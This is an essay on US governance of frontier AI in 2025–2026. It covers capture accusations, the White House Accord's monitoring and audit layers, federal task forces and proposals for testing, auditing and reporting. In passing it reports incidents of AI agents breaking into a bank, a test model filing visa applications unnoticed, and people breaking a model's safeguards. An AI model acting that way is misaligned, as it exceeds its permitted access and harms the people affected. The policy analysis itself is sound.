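In October 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark published an essay about the unpredictability of advanced AI. Sacks responded by accusing the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said it was damaging start-ups, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*. In February 2025 Vance had already suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

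This applies Stigler's theory to AI safety, and the theory gives it some support. Suppose compulsory audits cost each company $10 million a year. That is 2 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.015 percent for Anthropic at $65 billion. The rule would barely affect Anthropic but could slow a smaller rival. Anthropic's leaders might sincerely fear AI and still profit from the rules they recommend.

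However, the rules that Anthropic has supported leave most start-ups alone. California's SB 53, which it endorsed, puts its main reporting duties on developers with high revenue, and the June House draft set its threshold at $500 million. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball is sceptical of a central AI regulator but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. He also expects pressure from other groups, such as lawyers, doctors and teachers, who might want a regulator to protect their work from AI.

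Sacks's charge also fits badly with what happened next, because Anthropic got neither the mandatory rules it wanted nor favourable treatment. In 2026, after Anthropic previewed Mythos, the administration did become more worried about AI, and its chief economic adviser compared a possible vetting scheme to the approval of new drugs. But officials had a reason to worry that didn't depend on Anthropic's essays, since Mythos had found real security flaws. Sacks isn't neutral either, because venture capitalists make their money from start-ups.

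### The charge that talk of a race weakens the rules

Other critics think the real problem is the companies' appeals to competition with China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that companies and politicians use this competition to justify what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He quotes OpenAI's warning to the White House about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's description of a "global AI competition".

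According to Abiri, the sacrifice makes sense only under three assumptions:

- A country that moves faster gains a lasting lead.
- Rules slow innovation enough to matter.
- The faster country ends up safer overall.

He counters the first by citing a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months. He counters the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment. On the third, he argues that a race without safeguards spreads tools for cyberattacks, biological weapons and propaganda, and encourages countries to deploy systems they can't control. He adds that if every country reasons the same way, all of them become less safe.

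If America is only a few months ahead, that could also be a reason not to regulate, because a rule that delays its companies by a few months could erase the whole lead. Abiri needs to show that such a short lead isn't worth much, and his third argument gives more support for that. His evidence on innovation is also indirect because, as he acknowledges, much of the research concerns environmental rules. A car maker that has to cut emissions may not tell us much about an AI company that has to wait for a test.

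Defenders of a national override reply more modestly that following 50 different sets of rules would be expensive. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this case in May 2026 and warned that a patchwork of rules could hurt American competitiveness. This argument supports uniform national rules, whether strict or weak.

It is also doubtful that the companies' talk of a race with China caused much deregulation. Trump revoked Biden's AI order nearly two months before OpenAI and Google sent the submissions that Abiri quotes. The race can justify restrictions as easily as deregulation. Anthropic uses it to argue for tighter chip controls, and officials used it to explain the export order against Anthropic.

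### What the public thinks

In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, 59 percent of American adults had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 percent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. The questions were about different tasks, so the small gap doesn't mean people would rather leave AI to the companies.

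In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, two-thirds of midterm voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *US Midterms Results Present 'Real Moment for Change'* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that 56 percent in the same poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Earlier polls had found that few voters ranked AI among their most important issues. Voters may have changed their minds during the campaign, but they are also more likely to call AI important when asked about it directly than when they have to choose among AI, prices and a war.

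Despite distrust of the government, 58 percent of respondents in Pew's survey worried more that it wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

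## Rules that could outlast one administration

In late 2026, the frontier companies' main safety promises to the federal government were still in a one-page agreement with no legal force. Congress, the states and the companies have all proposed rules that would be harder to abandon. Good rules would let officials and companies keep sharing information while giving each side fewer chances to pressure or do favours for the other.

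### What the White House Accord requires

Each company that signed the White House Accord promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
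4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies will write the standards themselves at regular meetings.

Officials and companies agreed on dates at their meeting on 3 December. According to the White House statement that CNA carried, each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and announce by then how it will put its controls in place. It should have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the same day. The auditors will therefore start up to a month before the standards are due, and if they help write the standards in that time, they will later be checking their own work.

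A company that misses these dates breaks no law. The FTC might be able to sue a company that advertised an audit it never had, but missing a deadline isn't deception. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*), although their companies' data centres run many of the models.

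### Two task forces

The Super Intelligence Force is supposed to work out what the government should do next. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth, with former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times. Its report to Trump, due in mid-February 2027, will cover AI's risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from overregulation. Under its charter, the group will reportedly also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards.

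Clayton and the national cyber director run a working group on the Accord. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Pentagon's Emil Michael, one of the three vice chairs, is building a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and jailbreaks. Another vice chair, Scott Kupor, wants officials to be able to check the companies' safety claims. He suggested that auditors could report to a company's board while the government kept the power to verify and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

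The Justice Department created its own task force in a memo of 13 October. The task force's work includes coordinating investigations, setting priorities, writing guidance for prosecutors and acting as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force (National Law Review, 2026). If the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it when they want to open an AI investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle.

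The memo doesn't seem to require the task force's approval, but the Review expects the notices to slow investigations and give companies' lawyers another office to call. Suppose a prosecutor in San Francisco wants to investigate a company whose agents broke into a bank. The Washington officials who hear about it are also the department's link to the people negotiating with that company. They might have good reasons to keep the two matters separate, but a firm rule requiring it would be more reassuring.

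### Investigators who also negotiate

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is the third vice chair. He and Michael now help lead a body that asks OpenAI and Anthropic for voluntary promises. Ferguson's agency has subpoenaed both companies about their security incidents. Michael wrote the memo behind one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic, and a judge later found that designation to be retaliation.

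If Ferguson wanted OpenAI to accept a condition, he wouldn't have to mention the investigation, because the company's lawyers would already be thinking about it. A company could also offer the White House a concession in the hope of a gentler investigation. Outsiders would see a new promise and a closed case, but couldn't tell whether one was given in exchange for the other.

Michael's warning system has a more immediate problem, because it works only if companies report embarrassing things. Anthropic would have to tell the official who called it an "unacceptable national security threat" that someone had broken Claude's safeguards. Aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. The regulator generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone. AI companies would be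 harder to anonymize because there are so few of them, but Congress could still forbid agencies to use a report against the company that sent it.

The best defence of the Force is that the many agencies dealing with AI need one place to meet. In 2026 the NSA was reportedly using Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. The Commerce Department restricted Fable, and Anthropic says the department's own testers later praised the model's safeguards. A company can't satisfy agencies that want opposite things, and a forum without the FTC or the Pentagon would leave out two of the most important agencies. Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ δημιουργεί τη «Super Intelligence Force»* relays a Washington Post account that the Force's leaders represent different interests within the government, so they may also restrain one another.

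Agencies can share information without having their heads negotiate. Ferguson could stay out of talks with any company the FTC is investigating, and Michael could hand the warning system to someone with no part in the Anthropic dispute. People who fear capture may worry more about Kupor. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that he was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm's founders help fund Leading the Future, a political network that wants light regulation.

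### What the midterms change

In January 2027 Democrats will take over the committees of both chambers of Congress. They will decide which bills get hearings and will be able to subpoena documents and make executives testify. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that Robert Garcia, who is likely to chair the House Oversight Committee, advised the administration to "LAWYER UP". Several large Washington law firms have started hiring for this work, according to Bracy's *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (2026).

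Companies that seem close to Trump have the most to fear. Democrats are likely to examine SpaceX's government contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep* (2026). Because SpaceX now owns xAI, Democrats may also ask how xAI's Grok got onto the Pentagon's platform. OpenAI's president is a major donor to Trump's super PAC, so any decision in the company's favour could look suspicious, even if officials had good reasons for it. Anthropic's quarrels with the administration may help it with the new committee chairs, but Trump will control export licences until January 2029.

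A company under investigation by a committee can defend a contract more easily if it won the contract in open competition, because it can show the bids. If it won through friendships with officials, it has much less evidence to offer, and those officials may be under investigation too.

The new Democratic majority will find it easier to investigate than to pass laws. Democrats will have at least 54 Senate seats, but most major bills need 60 votes, and Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto". Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with exactly 54 senators, Democrats would need 13 Republicans to join them. Democrats also disagree among themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a moratorium on new data centres, while Representative Scott Peters thinks the debate has been "pretty devoid of fact."

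### How quickly executive arrangements end

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI less than 15 months after it was signed, ending its testing and reporting requirements for developers. A new president could drop the Accord, the Force and the order of June 2026 just as quickly, and Trump could do so sooner.

CAISI survived the change of president, though with a new name, new priorities and renegotiated agreements. Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes. So an executive arrangement can outlast a president if his successor finds it useful, but the successor decides its priorities and terms.

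A company that expects rules to disappear in two years has little reason to spend heavily on complying with them, and good reason to befriend whoever is in office. A law is harder to undo, because repealing it normally takes both chambers of Congress and the president.

The table compares the Accord with five alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who sees what? | Who can compel a company? | Who can punish it? | Who reviews the arrangement? |
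|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Auditors and a board committee see the company's controls | Nobody | Nobody, under the Accord itself | The companies, at their own meetings |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI sees models before release, and the public sees its findings | The government can require a test but can't block a release | The government, with penalties Congress would have to set | Congress |
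| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Licensed auditors see records, staff and systems | The federal government | The federal government, through fines | Congress, which must renew it after three years |
| Embedded evaluators | Evaluators see work inside the company, including unreleased models | Nobody, unless a law requires it | Nobody, unless a law allows it | Whoever appoints the evaluators |
| State-mandated audits | Auditors see what state law specifies | The state | The state | State legislatures and the courts |
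| Reports to Congress | Committees see what officials asked of companies | Committees, by subpoena | Congress, mainly by changing laws or budgets | Both parties, and eventually voters |

### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes mandatory CAISI testing of the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a launch, and the company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. OpenAI also wants yearly outside audits, whistleblower protections, and a federal override of state laws on the same risks.

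Without a veto, officials can't use the test to hold up a model until the company gives them something else. But the blueprint puts no new limit on the export powers that the government used against Anthropic ten days later.

The deadline is the weakest part of the plan. Suppose five companies each release a covered model every two months, or 30 models a year in total. If CAISI has two teams and each needs six weeks per model, they can test about 17. The other 13 could go on sale without a finished test. A president who disliked the law could undermine it without repealing it by leaving CAISI short of staff.

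Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that Congress could override state laws at once, while CAISI may need years to develop ways of measuring risks such as AI that improves itself. Until then, neither state nor federal rules would work. Khan also warns that the companies CAISI tests could capture it, because it would develop its methods with them. Congress could reduce both risks by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI is ready and by requiring it to publish its methods for comment before using them.

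Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. This would make the tests enforceable, but officials could also use the power to block models for political reasons. Congress could limit this power by allowing a block only when a model fails a published test, and only for a few weeks unless a judge extends it, conditions that the June export order would not have met.

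### Auditors with a licence

The June draft bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, relies more on auditors than on CAISI. It would require audits every six months and give the auditors full access to a company's records, staff and systems. CAISI would certify the auditors and get $100 million a year for three years. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

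The deadline would probably have made little difference to the visa applications from Anthropic's test model, because most of the delay came before the company noticed them. An auditor who asked in June how Anthropic monitored its tests might have shortened the delay.

The bill protects companies from political pressure fairly well, because its definition of "catastrophic risk" would be hard to apply to a chatbot's opinions on political issues such as tariffs. According to Broadband Breakfast, the term means a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or acts dangerously without meaningful human oversight.

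The bill does less to prevent capture, because each company pays its own auditor. An auditor paid equally by five companies would lose a fifth of its income by offending one of them. CAISI could instead assign the auditors and pay them from a fee on all the companies. But CAISI could also threaten an auditor's licence to get the result officials wanted, so auditors would need a right to appeal to a court. Khan suggests that because there are only about five frontier companies, government staff could do the audits faster and more independently. Government staff wouldn't depend on the companies for income, but using them would give the executive branch even more influence.

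Most criticism has been about the three-year freeze on state laws, which would let states regulate how people use AI but not how companies build it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, called this "a generational mistake", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the draft, replied that 50 different state laws would help China catch up.

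The freeze would end after three years, but the audits would end then too unless Congress renewed them. If the bill passed in 2027, the companies would have to follow its rules for less than one presidential term.

### Evaluators who stay, and states that can say no

An auditor who visits twice a year may miss what happens between visits. Evaluators who work inside a company, as Amodei has proposed, could watch models during training and internal tests, where several of the 2026 incidents began. For now, the company can end these evaluators' access.

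The evaluators' loyalty would depend on who employs them. Government evaluators might pass the company's plans to the Pentagon, while those paid by the company might be too forgiving. Even independent evaluators could come to sympathise with the people they see every day. Clayton has pointed to the Federal Reserve as a model for overseeing AI, but the Fed has had this problem too. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, claimed in a 2013 lawsuit that the New York Fed fired her for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a judge dismissed the case. A law could rotate evaluators to a different company every two years, bar them from taking jobs at companies they had examined, and let them send their findings to more than one agency.

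States can require audits too, as in Illinois's SB 315, and a president can't cancel a state law by executive order. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, is already in force and has its own penalties.

The administration can still hinder state regulation of AI. A new Justice Department task force has taken on the work of an earlier one, which the department set up to sue states over their AI laws. According to Bracy, the administration also helped defeat bills in Utah and Florida. But Democrats won several governorships and attorney general posts in November, so stalled bills may get another chance.

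OpenAI thinks the California, New York and Illinois measures already share their main requirements, which weakens the complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Khan is less sure, because the existing state, federal and European rules use different definitions, thresholds and reporting formats. States could fix this by accepting one another's audits. But they can't easily replace the federal government's classified knowledge, so a state auditor might find that a company's security was poor without learning which foreign intelligence service was trying to break in. States can also be captured by the companies they regulate, especially if they hope to attract those companies' data centres.

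### Making officials report too

Under these proposals, the government would mostly learn about the companies. To limit pressure from officials, Congress also needs to know what the government asks of the companies. It could require the White House, the Commerce Department and the Pentagon to send a list every three months to the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees. The list would include each request to delay or restrict a model, such as the earlier one to delay GPT-5.6, each customer that officials approved or rejected, and each meeting with a company about a pending rule.

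The list would help against capture as well. The CIA has had to tell congressional committees about covert operations since the 1970s, so secrecy needn't prevent such reports. Publishing most of the list a year later would help users investigate if they suspected that officials had influenced a model, although after *Murthy* they would probably still find it hard to sue.

Members of Congress might leak the list, or use it to attack companies that support the other party. A president might refuse to hand over some White House conversations. Sending the same list to both parties would make selective leaks easier to answer, but a dispute over withheld conversations could still end up in court. Congress also couldn't tell from these reports whether a model is dangerous, so tests and audits would still be necessary.

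### What could become law before 2029

Trump could veto any of these federal proposals, but he and the Democrats still have to agree on the yearly bills that fund the government. Democrats could try to add CAISI's authorisation, or a duty to report to Congress, to one of those bills. Such attempts often fail, as when supporters of overriding state AI laws couldn't attach their plan to the annual defence bill.

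The Accord may offer an easier start. It includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump and six companies signed that text, so they would find it awkward to oppose a bill that made the same four layers compulsory. Congress would still have to add a common standard for the auditors and a penalty for companies that ignore them, because the Accord has neither.
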